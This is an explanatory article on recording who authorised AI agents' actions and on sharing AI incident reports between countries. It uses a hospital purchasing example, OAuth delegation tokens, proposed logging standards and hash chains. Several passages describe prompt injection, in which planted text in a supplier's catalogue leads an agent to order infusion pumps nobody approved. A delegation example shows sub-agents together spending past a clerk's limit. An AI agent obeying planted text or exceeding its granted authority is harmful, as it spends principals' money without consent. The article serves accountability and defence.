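# Records of who authorised AI actions, and the sharing of serious AI failures and near misses between countries

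## What is recorded, what is reported, and how the two depend on each other

An authorisation record links an action by an AI system to the person who permitted it, the limits that person set and the time. AI incident reporting means telling a regulator, an industry body or another country that an AI system has failed, or nearly failed, in a way that others should know about. Researchers and some governments want to extend both, so that every consequential action by an AI system has a record and countries exchange reports on serious failures, as they already do in aviation and nuclear safety. The two ideas have mostly separate histories, but in practice the quality of a report depends largely on the records behind it, even for small failures.

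Suppose a clerk in a hospital's stores office orders supplies through an AI agent, which is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions in other systems. This agent can read suppliers' catalogues, fill in order forms and submit them. The clerk types a request for more surgical gloves. The next morning, the hospital owes £18,000 for two infusion pumps that nobody approved.

The hospital is the agent's principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. The clerk gives the instructions, but the order is placed in the hospital's name and with its money. Submitting the order is the action. The company that developed the agent is its provider, and the hospital is also the deployer because it uses the agent in its own work. The provider, hospital and supplier probably each keep a log, a list of time-stamped entries that software writes as it runs. The supplier's log will have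 an order from a valid account, and the provider's log may have the text that went into and came out of the AI model. It is quite possible that no log records what the clerk permitted.

### Who is acting, what they may do, and who answers for it

Authentication establishes who is acting. The supplier's website did this when it checked the account name and password, and it correctly identified the order as coming from the hospital. But if the agent uses the clerk's own login, the supplier's log will list the clerk as the buyer, and nobody reading it later will be able to tell that software placed the order.

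Authorisation determines what the actor may do. People often confuse the permission that software enforces with the permission that a person gave. The hospital's account might be able to buy anything up to £50,000, but the clerk gave permission only for gloves. The pumps were within the account's limit, so every automatic check passed even though the clerk hadn't asked for them.

Accountability concerns who answers for the result, which can mean paying for it, explaining it or putting it right. This depends on contracts, the law and the hospital's own rules about who may hand purchasing to a machine. A log only supplies facts to which people apply those rules.

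An agent can cause harm even when authentication works properly. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on security incident reporting for agents, describes two ways this happens. An agent can faithfully carry out a dangerous instruction from a trusted, authenticated user. It can also cause harm through a trusted, benign tool after a prompt injection, in which someone plants text in material the agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. A line hidden in a catalogue page might be enough to produce the hospital's order. The login would be genuine and the ordering tool would work as intended, but no one at the hospital would have chosen the purchase.

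### Incidents, near misses and the messages about them

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, has published draft definitions. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event, or series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm. The harm may be to health, the running of critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. Financial loss counts as harm to property under this definition, so the pumps would qualify if the hospital could not get its money back. The paper defines an AI hazard as an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to such harm. Reporting laws usually add a threshold of severity, which varies from law to law.

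A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. The pump order would be a near miss if someone at the supplier found it odd, rang the hospital and cancelled it. Perset and Aranda classify near misses as hazards. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, classify them as incidents and reserve "hazard" for a condition of the system itself, such as an agent's tendency to obey text in catalogues. The cancelled order would therefore be a hazard in one scheme and an incident in the other, and countries that adopted different schemes could not usefully compare their incident totals.

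A notification is a first, fast message that something has happened. An investigation collects evidence and tries to establish the cause. A report comes later than the notification and explains the event. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, gives a practical reason to keep notifications separate from reports. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* warns that some reporting deadlines assume a finished analysis of causes, so companies either send in premature and unreliable accounts or carry an unrealistic burden. The hospital could send a notification within an hour of opening the invoice, but it could not truthfully explain the purchase that soon.

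The Forum also distinguishes reporting from both information sharing and incident response. Information sharing is the continuing exchange of safety knowledge, which does not need a particular event to trigger it. Incident response means containing a failure and recovering from it, and a duty to report does not by itself give anyone the capacity to do that.

### From record to cause, and from cause to lesson

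The invoice for the pumps is consistent with at least five explanations:

- The clerk set no limits, and the agent took a note about a broken pump, lower down in the same email thread, as part of the request.
- The clerk did set limits, and the agent ignored them.
- A catalogue page contained planted text.
- The agent handed the order to another agent, which never received the clerk's limits.
- The agent asked for gloves, and the ordering software attached the wrong product code.

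Each of these causes needs a different fix, often by different people. Better instructions to staff would help with the missing limits but not with planted text. Correcting a product code is up to the maker of the ordering software and has little to do with AI. Without a record made at the time, an investigator can rely only on the clerk's memory and guesswork.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) groups the information useful for investigating an incident into activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about tools. Activity logs cover the agent's standing instructions, the outside information it took in, and entries from the scaffolding, the software around the model that feeds it context and runs its tools. At the hospital, a stored copy of the catalogue page as the agent read it would show whether the agent had followed planted text or ignored a limit. The provider's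 change log would show whether an update had altered the agent the night before. Reading a catalogue page is hardly a consequential action, so a log of only consequential actions would include the order but omit any planted text that caused it.

The developer and the deployer hold much of this material, and other people who report an incident will often have no access to it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* suggests that the companies could either attach the information to the incident report or keep it and make it available to investigators on request. Some of it is sensitive, such as users' prompts and the documentation of proprietary models.

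Records also have to be kept until someone needs them. Older recorders overwrite their earliest data as they fill up. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) reports that an older flight data recorder typically holds 17 to 25 hours of data, and an older car event recorder as little as 30 seconds. That is long enough for crashes, which are noticed immediately, but too short for a hospital that finds the pumps when it checks its accounts at the end of the month. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, recommends that reporting rules specify which data the developers of frontier models (general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time) must preserve.

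Most of this work needs records, but records alone are not enough. Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024), in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, staged a mock accident in which one of several role-playing volunteers wore a powered frame on the upper body. Other volunteers, acting as investigators, interviewed the subject of the accident and the witnesses, then considered their testimony alongside data from the machine's recorder. They had to address what happened, why it happened, and what changes would prevent it from happening again. An investigator at the hospital would also need both testimony and recorded data, because a log can show that the clerk clicked a confirmation button but not whether the clerk had read the screen.

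People can learn from a report once it includes a cause. A report containing only the sentence "An AI agent bought equipment that nobody approved" gives another hospital a reason to worry but no idea what to change. Wei and Heim find this weakness in the existing public databases of AI incidents, which often lack the information that people would need to learn from an event. Records too thin for most learning can still support early warning. If nine hospitals sent that same sentence in one week, the provider would have good grounds to switch off the ordering function before anyone understood the fault.

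The last link is a common reporting form. Suppose a hospital in another country uses the same agent. If both countries stored the product's name and version in the same field, the hospital's regulator could look up earlier failures of that product. Otherwise, it would have to search free-text accounts in a foreign language. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) set out such a form for the OECD in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*. They collected 88 possible criteria from four existing databases and classification schemes and kept 29. They argue that countries should align their reporting systems before building them, because doing so afterwards would be costly and inefficient.

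Seven of the 29 criteria are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's connection to the incident, details of the person submitting, supporting material, severity, and type of harm. The optional criteria include the AI system's name, the organisation behind it, its level of autonomy, and whether several AI systems interacted. No criterion covers who authorised the action or within what limits. The hospital could therefore fill in every mandatory field correctly without naming the AI system or saying who authorised its action. Perset and colleagues designed the form so that anyone can submit it, and they expect that policymakers may want further guidelines for information on causes from actors with privileged access. Those guidelines would be a natural place to request an authorisation record.

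A shared form also does not determine when a report should cross a border. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) point out in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* that reporting requirements are emerging, but there are no operational criteria for deciding when an incident needs more than national handling.

### Where the two ideas came from

The idea of a recorder came from robotics. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) credits Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka with proposing an "ethical black box", a robot's equivalent of the flight data recorder. Among other data, it would store the internal states of the robot's ethical governor, the component that checks the robot's intended actions against ethical rules, so that an investigator could find out why the robot had made a wrong decision. The paper left open which data the box must record, how often, over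 what period and with what privacy protection.

In 2020, *Robot Accident Investigation* listed some of the data to record: sensor inputs, commands to the robot's moving parts, internal status data and the high-level decisions of its AI. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (2022) offered a draft open standard for the recorder and included near misses among the events it would help people investigate. Winfield and colleagues ran their mock accidents partly to develop and test the recording technology. Records also depend on investigations, because it is hard to know which fields a record needs until someone has tried to explain a failure with it.

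These designs centre on what a machine sensed, decided and did. Who had permitted the action seems to have become a pressing question later, when AI systems began using their own accounts and spending other people's money.

Public databases of AI failures appeared from about 2020. Wei and Heim name the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Vulnerability Database as the most prominent. All three collect submissions from the public, filter them and publish the results. Most of the top contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society, and the OECD's monitor, which began in 2023, gathers its cases from the news media. So for several years, it was mostly robotics researchers who worked on recorders, while reports of AI failures came largely from people with no access to the systems that had failed.

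In 2026 AI agents broke out of test environments and into the systems of outside companies, and heads of government took up a subject that had been left to specialists. Twenty-two political leaders urged countries that September to set up systems for sharing reports of serious safety incidents, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Two days after they launched their call, the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio asked a United Nations Security Council meeting for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared reporting mechanism, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). His request for a definition suggests that the OECD's 2024 draft had not settled the matter.

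### Aims that pull against each other

People want records and reports for at least three purposes: to assign responsibility, to learn, and to warn others early. The hospital's finance director wants to know who pays for the pumps. Other hospitals want to know the cause, and they want a prompt warning while it is still unknown.

Wei and Heim compared reporting systems in nine safety-critical industries in the United States. They observe that a single system rarely pursues both learning and accountability, because the two goals often require opposite designs, and they suggest that governments may need separate systems. A voluntary scheme that sent reports straight to a regulator, for example, would fail if the people reporting expected fines. Similarly, a hospital clerk who expects a disciplinary hearing has good reason to send the pumps back and tell no one. The same problem probably affects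 logs. A detailed log is the best means of finding a cause and also the best evidence against whoever kept it, so an organisation that fears blame can protect itself by recording less, unless a rule sets a minimum.

The sharpest disagreement is over near misses. The Frontier Model Forum thinks voluntary sharing generally suits them better, since broad mandatory triggers could bury serious signals under a mass of reports and discourage companies from volunteering early warnings. Its members are among the companies that would have to report, which is a reason for some caution about its conclusion, though the worry about volume is fair. GovAI wants mandatory regimes to include near misses, along with safe harbours, which are rules that protect those who report promptly and candidly from some or all penalties. It recommends that governments begin with a pilot.

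## What an authorisation record contains and how it follows a delegated task

An authorisation record is useful if someone can later compare what an agent did with what a person allowed. For the hospital's infusion pumps, only the order was on record. For that comparison, software has to write entries at three points: when the person gives permission, when a check decides whether that permission allows a particular action, and when the action takes effect. The table shows what those entries might contain if the agent had bought gloves as the clerk asked.

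| Field | Example entry | What an investigator could not tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Person | The clerk, identified by a hospital login | Whom to ask about the request |
| The person's authority | Purchasing rules, March version: stores clerks may commit up to £2,000 | Whether the clerk was entitled to permit the purchase |
| Agent and model version | Ordering agent 3.2 and the exact version of the model it runs on | Whether an update had changed the agent |
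| Permitted action | Buy surgical gloves | Whether other goods were part of the task |
| Limits and expiry | £400 in total, until 17:00 that day | Whether the price and the timing were acceptable |
| What the person saw | A copy of the confirmation screen | What the clerk could have known when confirming |
| Decision | Allowed at 10:42, with the rule applied | Whether any check came before the order |
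| Action taken | Order for 40 boxes of gloves, £380 | What the agent did |
| Outcome | Supplier accepted the order | Whether anyone could still cancel it |

The person's authority is easy to leave out. A login identifies the clerk, but whether a stores clerk may commit £2,000 depends on a hospital rule, and the hospital may change that rule before anyone investigates. The record therefore needs the version of the rule in force on the day. It also needs the version of the model, because a provider can replace the model underneath an agent without changing the agent's name, and an investigator who has only the name could spend weeks testing the wrong software.

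### One order, a standing limit or a general policy

The clerk in the table approved one request. People also give permission in broader ways, and a log entry that reads "approved" could refer to any of them.

With a single approval, a person sees a particular order, including the items and the price, and accepts or refuses it. The record ties one person to one action, which is fairly strong evidence of permission, though it doesn't show how much thought the person gave the decision.

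A standing permission covers actions that the person who gave it never sees. The clerk might tell the agent to reorder gloves whenever stock runs low, up to £1,000 a month. Each order's record has to point back to that permission and include the month's total so far, because a £300 order would breach the limit if the agent had already spent more than £700 that month.

An organisation's general policy is further still from the individual order. Suppose the finance director adopts a rule that any agent may reorder anything on an approved list. The director may never have heard of this agent, let alone this order. If the log names only the clerk who started the agent, the director's permission will appear to have come from the clerk. The record should identify the policy, its version and whoever adopted it.

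*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) explains why requiring a person to approve every request an agent makes is a poor safeguard. The paper was written for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used standards for signing in to websites. If a marketing analyst tells an agent to move an advertising budget to wherever it gets the most clicks, that one instruction could lead to hundreds of requests within seconds. An analyst who had to approve each of them would soon approve them all without reading. The paper suggests that people set limits in advance as machine-readable rules, for example on budgets or types of data, and that software ask for approval only when a request looks unusual.

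One existing protocol sends such a request to the person's phone while the agent waits or does other work. Auth0's *Closing the Audit Gap in Human-to-Agent Delegation*, from a company that sells login software, recommends attaching the same run number to the approval and to the later action. Otherwise the organisation has to use the times in two separate logs to guess which approval belongs to which action.

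### Why an agent looks like its user

When a person connects an agent to an online service, the two systems normally use OAuth, a protocol that lets one application act in another on a person's behalf without handling that person's password. The agent receives a piece of data called an access token, which it sends with every request. If the token identifies only the clerk, the service logs the clerk, just as it would if the agent had used the clerk's login. Adding more detail to the log does not help much, since a service can accurately record the time, the file and the token without recording that software made the request.

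South's OpenID paper calls this impersonation and contrasts it with delegation, in which the agent has its own identity and proves that it is acting for someone else. Delegation is harder to arrange for agents that click buttons and fill in forms in a web browser, as a person would. These agents bypass the interfaces where a service would check a token, and according to the paper, their actions are nearly impossible to distinguish from the user's.

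### From the clerk's grant to the supplier's log

For agents that do use those interfaces, the remedy works in five steps:

1. The clerk signs in to the hospital's authorisation server, the system that checks identities and issues tokens, and grants the agent permission to place orders.
2. The agent proves its own identity to the server with a credential that belongs to the agent alone.
3. The agent asks for a token to use with the supplier. The server issues one with the clerk's identifier in the "sub" (subject) field and the agent's identifier in the "act" (actor) field, along with a scope, which is a label for what the token permits, and an expiry time.
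4. The agent sends the order with this token. The supplier's software checks that a server it trusts issued the token, that the token is still valid and that the scope covers the request.
5. The supplier's software accepts or refuses the order and logs both identifiers with its decision.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, is the published standard for the exchange in step 3. It allows impersonation as well as delegation, so a company can use token exchange without its logs separating people from agents. To separate them, the company has to issue tokens with the "act" field filled in, and the services that receive the tokens have to log that field.

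Even then, the token covers only part of the record in the table. A scope is often a short label such as "orders.create", with no price limit and no trace of what the clerk saw. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose a fuller arrangement with separate tokens for the user, the agent and the permission:

- The user's ID token is the one that people already use in everyday logins.
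- The agent-ID token identifies the agent and can include its documentation, its capabilities and its known limitations.
- The delegation token authorises this agent to act for this user. The user signs it, and it contains references to the other two tokens, the limits, and an expiry time or an address where a service can check whether the user has withdrawn it.

A supplier would verify that all three belong together before accepting an order. The delegation token can also include a logging address, so that the supplier can send its record of the order back to the hospital. The user's signature is meant to show that the user knowingly granted the listed permissions, which is an improvement on a setting that an administrator might have switched on for everybody. However, the design is a proposal built on existing protocols, and suppliers and identity providers would need to support a kind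 of token that they do not yet handle.

### When the agent hands the task on

Agents increasingly pass parts of a task to other agents. The series of handovers from a person to an agent, and from that agent to others, is a delegation chain. OAuth token exchange can represent one by placing one "act" field inside another:

```
{
  "sub": "clerk-17",
  "act": {
    "sub": "sub-agent-A",
    "act": { "sub": "ordering-agent" }
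  },
  "scope": "orders.create"
}
```

Here sub-agent A is acting for the clerk, and the ordering agent had the task before it. A supplier cannot rely on much of this chain, even though it looks complete. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, point out that earlier actors in a nested token are informational only, and that the standard does not define how to preserve and validate the path when one exchange follows another. An agent in the middle of the chain might therefore drop out of the history without the supplier noticing. Prasad and colleagues propose six profiles to fill this gap, which differ in how much of the chain an outside service can see.

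The common types of token also have no consistent way to record who is acting for whom, according to *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026). An investigator who assumes that a token's subject is always a human will blame the wrong party when a system names the agent as the subject.

Permissions should get narrower with each handover. The ordering agent can buy from any approved supplier, but a sub-agent that buys only dressings needs access only to suppliers of dressings. South's OpenID paper describes two ways to do this. The agent can request a narrower token from the authorisation server each time, which keeps control in one place but adds a delay. Or it can use a type of token that any holder can restrict further without contacting the server. This is faster and works across loosely connected systems, but makes permission difficult to withdraw. If the clerk cancels the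 ordering agent's access at noon, there is no clear way to cancel a restricted copy that a sub-agent received at 11:55. The record therefore also needs the time at which each party learned of a cancellation. Otherwise, an order placed at 12:03 will look like disobedience even if the sub-agent had not yet learned of the cancellation.

### Two orders under one €5,000 limit

Suppose a clerk at a hospital in Dublin, who may commit up to €10,000, permits an agent to buy ward supplies for up to €5,000. The agent hands dressings to sub-agent A and syringes to sub-agent B. Sub-agent A spends €4,800 and sub-agent B spends €3,000. A full set of records would look like this:

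| Time | Record | Parties | Content | Check at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | Grant | Clerk to ordering agent | Ward supplies, up to €5,000, until 17:00 | Within the clerk's €10,000: passed |
| 09:02 | Delegation | Ordering agent to sub-agent A | Dressings, up to €5,000, until 17:00 | No wider than the grant: passed |
| 09:02 | Delegation | Ordering agent to sub-agent B | Syringes, up to €5,000, until 17:00 | No wider than the grant: passed |
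| 09:10 | Action | Sub-agent A to dressings supplier | Order for €4,800, accepted | Below €5,000: passed |
| 09:14 | Action | Sub-agent B to syringe supplier | Order for €3,000, accepted | Below €5,000: passed |

Every record is accurate and every check passed, yet the agents spent €7,800, €2,800 more than the clerk allowed. Neither supplier could have noticed, since each received one order within the limit on the token. The delegation also followed the rule about narrowing, because each sub-agent had a smaller range of goods than the ordering agent and the same ceiling.

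The checks tested whether each order was below €5,000, but the clerk's limit applied to the total of all orders placed under the 09:00 grant, however many agents the task passed through. If an agent copies a limit of *L* to *n* sub-agents and each places one order, total spending can reach *n* × *L* even though every order passes its check. With ten sub-agents and the clerk's limit of €5,000, the total could reach €50,000.

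The ordering agent could avoid this by dividing the money. But if it had given each sub-agent €2,500, both orders would have failed, and a split that covered the dressings would have required knowing their price in advance. A running balance is more flexible. After the first order the balance would have been €200, so the order for €3,000 would have failed. The drawback is that every sub-agent must contact whoever keeps the balance before it buys anything, and the keeper must set the money aside at once. If both sub-agents asked at the same moment and were both told "€5,000 left", both orders could still go through and together exceed the limit.

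The OpenID paper sensibly suggests limiting how many operations an agent may perform, to contain the damage when a cancellation arrives late. That limit would not have helped here because each sub-agent placed only one order.

Without a balance, the hospital can still find the breach afterwards, but only by collecting both suppliers' records, tracing each back to the same grant and adding the amounts. If any link is missing, the hospital can't connect the two purchases, and each looks normal on its own.

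The clerk's own words are also ambiguous. "Orders up to €5,000" could mean €5,000 in total or €5,000 for each order, and on the second reading nothing went wrong. South and colleagues warn that natural language is often not precise enough for enforcement. The grant in the table, "up to €5,000", has the same flaw. A good record would have a field for whether the limit applies to each order, to the whole task or to a period of time.

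### The proposed formats, tried on the same orders

Several published designs keep a record that follows a task down a chain of agents. *HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026) describes the Human Delegation Provenance protocol, which keeps the history in one token. The token starts with the identity of the person who authorised the task and the scope they approved. Each agent that takes on the task adds an entry with its identifier, the time and a short summary of what it intends to do, and a signature ties the new entry to everything before it. A recipient can verify the chain offline, using the issuer's public key and the current session's identifier.

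For the two orders in Dublin, this would establish that both tasks came from the clerk, but it would probably not reveal the overspend. The scope has fields for data sensitivity, permitted tools and the maximum number of handovers, but none for money, so the €5,000 would be recorded in a free-text statement of intent. If the ordering agent gave each sub-agent a copy of the token, each copy would grow separately, and neither copy would contain the other sub-agent's order.

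Dalugoda acknowledges the protocol's limits. It records what the person authorised and leaves enforcement to other software. In version 0.1, the issuer's key signs every entry, so a signature shows that the issuer's system recorded the handover but does not prove that sub-agent A produced the entry. A later version is supposed to give agents their own keys. An agent that has followed planted instructions could also add a genuine entry with a misleading summary. Even so, the protocol goes well beyond common practice. Dalugoda cites a survey of 30 deployed agent systems in which only one, ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests cryptographically.

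Two 2026 drafts submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) take different approaches to authorisation records. The IETF publishes many of the internet's technical standards.

Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, divide the records among the parties. The user's software records prompts and approvals, the agent records its actions and handovers, and the outside service records what reached it. They propose four types of record:

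- Interaction records cover what passed between the person and the agent, including approvals and refusals.
- Action records cover requests to outside systems.
- Delegation records identify who handed authority to whom, with what scope and constraints.
- Authorisation transition records cover each change in what the agent may do, such as a new approval, a narrower scope, a cancellation or an expiry.

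The last type records changes in permission during a task, so an auditor can distinguish what the agent was allowed to do at 09:14 from what it was allowed to do at 09:00. All the records of a task share a trace identifier. The Dublin hospital could collect every record with that identifier and add up the orders, relying on the suppliers' records rather than the agents' own reports of what they did.

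That depends on the suppliers' cooperation. Kuehlewind and Birkholz say their design cannot deal with a service that refuses to record what happened, or with collusion among all the parties. They also see a privacy risk, because a shared identifier can let outsiders work out who took part in a task and roughly how large it was. They suggest replacing the chain with an opaque code at the edge of the organisation and keeping the key inside. The hospital could then still add up the two orders without the suppliers being able to do so.

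*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) is more concrete but covers less of the permission. It requires twelve fields in every record, including the agent's identifier and version, the type of action and the outcome. The model identifier is optional. None of the twelve fields identifies the person who authorised the action, and the optional field for a human operator is for cases where someone stepped in or overrode the agent. A valid record of the €4,800 order could therefore omit the clerk.

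The amount would be missing too. To protect privacy, Sharif's format stores a hash of the order details, a short fingerprint from which nobody can read the original, so the details themselves have to be stored in a separate system. Agents working in parallel also keep separate sessions, which the parent's delegation record links together. To reconstruct the total, an auditor would have to follow two links and then look up the prices in the separate system.

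Sharif's draft is stronger on timing because it requires each record to state whether the software wrote it before, during or after the action. A record written afterwards can document the order but cannot prove that anything checked the order first. For high-risk systems, the draft calls for one record of the decision before any payment and another of the result.

Neither draft is an adopted standard. Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, and it expires after six months unless the author renews it. Both carry the IETF's usual notice that nobody should cite them except as "work in progress". Sharif's is labelled "Standards Track", the status its author hopes for, while Kuehlewind and Birkholz intend theirs only as information. Dalugoda's protocol was also an individual submission. OAuth token exchange, by contrast, has been through public review and the IETF has approved it as a proposed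 standard, so a company can build on it with less fear that it will change or disappear.

There is broader agreement on the aim than on the format. Researchers, AI companies and government institutes met in Singapore in May 2026 and then issued ten principles for managing AI agents. Under the auditability principle, authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both during a task and afterwards. Developers should log inputs, tool use, outputs and reasoning, and deployers should protect those logs and fit them to the setting. Where several agents work together, whoever runs the coordinating software is responsible for keeping the trail coherent. In the Dublin case, that party is also best placed to keep the running balance. However, the auditability principle focuses on what the agent did, and a separate principle on identity covers delegated authority.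 An organisation that adopted only the auditability principle might have good logs of what the agents did but a poor record of the clerk's limit.

### Signed mandates in payment schemes

Payments are well suited to more exact permissions because banks and shops already need to settle disputes about who agreed to what. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses mandates, which are signed digital statements of what a user has authorised. Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for secure login, describes a checkout mandate for what the user wants to buy and a payment mandate for how to pay. Each starts as an open mandate, with a budget and other conditions, and becomes a closed mandate once the basket and price are final.

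The difference between open and closed mandates resembles that between a standing permission and a single approval. The clerk's €5,000 would go in an open mandate, and the orders for €4,800 and €3,000 in closed ones. Someone would still have to check the total of the closed mandates against the open one.

There is little sign that mandates are in routine use. Google contributed AP2 to the FIDO Alliance in 2026, alongside a related scheme developed with Mastercard, and in May Kaushik wrote that standardisation was still to be done. Lumar's *AP2*, a page from a website-analysis company, described adoption in late July as "early pilots" and found no verified production deployment by a third party. This is weak evidence because Lumar isn't an authority on payments, but it is consistent with the other evidence. According to AP2's documentation, the initial version supports payments such as credit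 and debit cards, and bank transfers are planned for later, so a hospital that pays its suppliers by transfer would probably have to wait.

### Permission for a tool and permission for a task

A token's scope can be wider than the person intended, just as the hospital's account could buy far more than gloves. In Kuehlewind and Birkholz's draft, the agent uses the sample permission "calendar.write" to create one event, but the same permission might also let it delete a year of appointments.

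South and colleagues explain why this is hard to fix. They separate resource scoping, which covers the files, accounts and tools an agent may use, from task scoping, which covers what it may do with them. Conventional software can reliably enforce limits on resources because it can list them, but tasks are too open-ended to list. People find it easier to describe tasks in ordinary language, but a person or a model then has to interpret the description.

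South and colleagues recommend limits on resources as the foundation, with a language model to help write them. A user might ask for access to everything about one project except the financial folders. The model turns this into a formal rule that lists the folders, and the user reviews the rule before it takes effect. They leave the reliability of that translation to future work. A mistranslated rule would still be precise and enforceable, so it seems wise to store the user's original words next to it in the record.

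The "person" field can also be hard to fill in. The OpenID paper notes that no popular protocol supports an agent that serves several people at once, as in a team's chat channel. For example, a nurse might ask for syringes and a manager might add "and whatever else is low", when only the manager may approve purchases. The agent then has to handle two sets of permissions in one conversation. Recording everyone in the channel as the principal would hide whose words permitted which order.

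Broad grants are the hardest case because nothing about them looks faulty. Suppose the Dublin clerk had told the agent to handle all purchasing for the year, with no price limit. Every field in the record would be filled in and every order would pass, including one for two infusion pumps that the agent placed after reading planted text. The record would show that the clerk gave that permission, which would help the hospital decide who answers for the order. It would be little help in finding the cause, because an investigator would have no limit to check the order against. Narrower grants provide such limits, but they also lead to more approval requests and more chances for a tired clerk to accept one unread.

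## Making the record hard to alter and its gaps easy to see

Authorisation records are computer files that an administrator can often edit. The Dublin hospital's records showed that its agents had spent €7,800 against a €5,000 limit. If someone later changed the €4,800 order to €1,800, the total would fall to €4,800 and the records would no longer show the overspend. A tamper-evident log is designed to let a reader detect later changes or deletions, though it does not prevent them.

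Few agent systems have even this protection. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compared existing approaches to agent safety and accountability and found only two with any tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records.

### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns any piece of data into a short string of fixed length, which is 32 bytes for the widely used function SHA-256. The same input always gives the same hash, but changing even one character gives a hash that looks unrelated. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same SHA-256 hash. An auditor who noted a record's hash yesterday can therefore check whether the record has changed by hashing it again today, without having kept a copy.

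A digital signature links a record to a private key, which the signer keeps secret. Software uses the private key to compute the signature. Anyone can have the matching public key and use it to check that the signature belongs to the record. If someone edits the record after signing, the check fails. A valid signature shows only that somebody used the private key on exactly this record, so the record could still be false, and that person could have stolen the key.

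Signing each record separately also doesn't reveal whether one is missing. If someone deleted the €3,000 order along with its signature, every remaining signature would still be valid.

### Linking each record to the one before

A hash chain makes each record depend on all the earlier ones. For each new record, the software computes a link from the record itself and the previous link:

```
h(i) = H(record i, h(i−1))
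```

Here *H* is the hash function and *h(i)* is the link stored with record *i*. The first record has no predecessor, so the software uses a fixed starting value, such as a row of zeros.

In the example below, someone changes the amount in the second of three records from the Dublin hospital. The links are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Record | Content after the change | Link stored at the time | Link recomputed by an auditor |
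|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Grant: ward supplies, up to €5,000 | a41f | a41f |
| 2 | Order for €1,800 (originally €4,800) | 7c09 | 53de |
| 3 | Order for €3,000 | e2b6 | 0b97 |

Record 1 comes before the change, so its link still matches. Record 2 now gives 53de instead of 7c09. Record 3 is unchanged, but its link depends on record 2's link, so it no longer matches either. In a log of 10,000 records, a change to record 2 would break 9,999 links.

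However, anyone who holds the whole log can repair the chain after changing an entry. The hash function is public, so the person who changed the amount could also replace 7c09 with 53de and e2b6 with 0b97 to make the log consistent again. Signing the links would stop an outsider from doing this, but not the hospital if it holds the signing key.

Deleting records from the end of the chain is even easier. If record 3 disappears, records 1 and 2 still form a valid chain. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a proposed design for agents that work across organisations, includes a short test of its own log. The check caught changed entries and forged signatures but missed deletions from the end, because nothing recorded how long the chain should be.

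Giving the latest link to an outsider remedies both problems. If the hospital had sent e2b6 to its auditor at 09:15, the auditor would notice that the repaired chain ended in 0b97 and the shortened one in 7c09. The auditor would need to keep only that value and would not have to see any of the orders.

### Keys that change after every entry

Computer scientists worked on this problem long before AI agents existed. They usually worried that an intruder would break into a machine and then edit its log to hide the break-in. Such a log needs to stop an intruder who obtains today's secret key from altering yesterday's entries. *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, by Ma and Tsudik, credits Bellare and Yee with first defining this property.

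In the late 1990s, Schneier and Kelsey's *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* described a way to detect changes to earlier log entries, using a hash chain and a key that changes after each entry. The logging machine and a separate trusted machine share a starting key. After writing an entry, the logging machine hashes its key to get the next one and permanently erases the old one. An intruder who breaks in at entry 500 finds the current key but cannot run the hash function backwards to get the key for entry 499. The trusted machine still has the starting key, so it can work forwards through all the keys and check every entry.

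Schneier and Kelsey acknowledged that cryptography cannot protect entries written after an intruder takes control of a machine, because the intruder can then make it record anything. They added that cryptography can reveal a deletion, but preventing one requires a medium that nobody can overwrite, such as a paper printout. They also proposed that machines copy each other's latest links into their own logs, so that a rewritten log would contradict the others.

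Ma and Tsudik showed that these early schemes could not detect the removal of entries from the end of the log unless the trusted machine had a record of how many there should be. In their alternative, the logging machine combines each new signature with a single running signature for the whole log and erases the separate ones. Someone who removed the last ten entries could hide it only with the running signature from before those entries, which the machine has overwritten. Checking one entry then requires checking all of them, so Ma and Tsudik also describe an extension that keeps the separate signatures.

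### Merkle trees and outside witnesses

To confirm that a plain chain of a million entries includes one order, stored as record 2, an auditor would have to follow the links from that record to the latest one. A Merkle tree makes this check much shorter. As transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* explains, the software hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until only one hash, called the tree head, remains. Changing any record changes the tree head.

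With four records, the calculation looks like this:

```
A = H(record 1)    B = H(record 2)
D = H(record 3)    F = H(record 4)
C = H(A, B)        G = H(D, F)
tree head = H(C, G)
```

To prove that record 2 is in the log, the hospital gives the auditor the record and two hashes, A and G. The auditor hashes the record to get B, combines A and B to get C, and combines C and G to get a tree head. If it matches the one the auditor already holds, record 2 was in the log in exactly this form. The auditor doesn't need to see the other three records.

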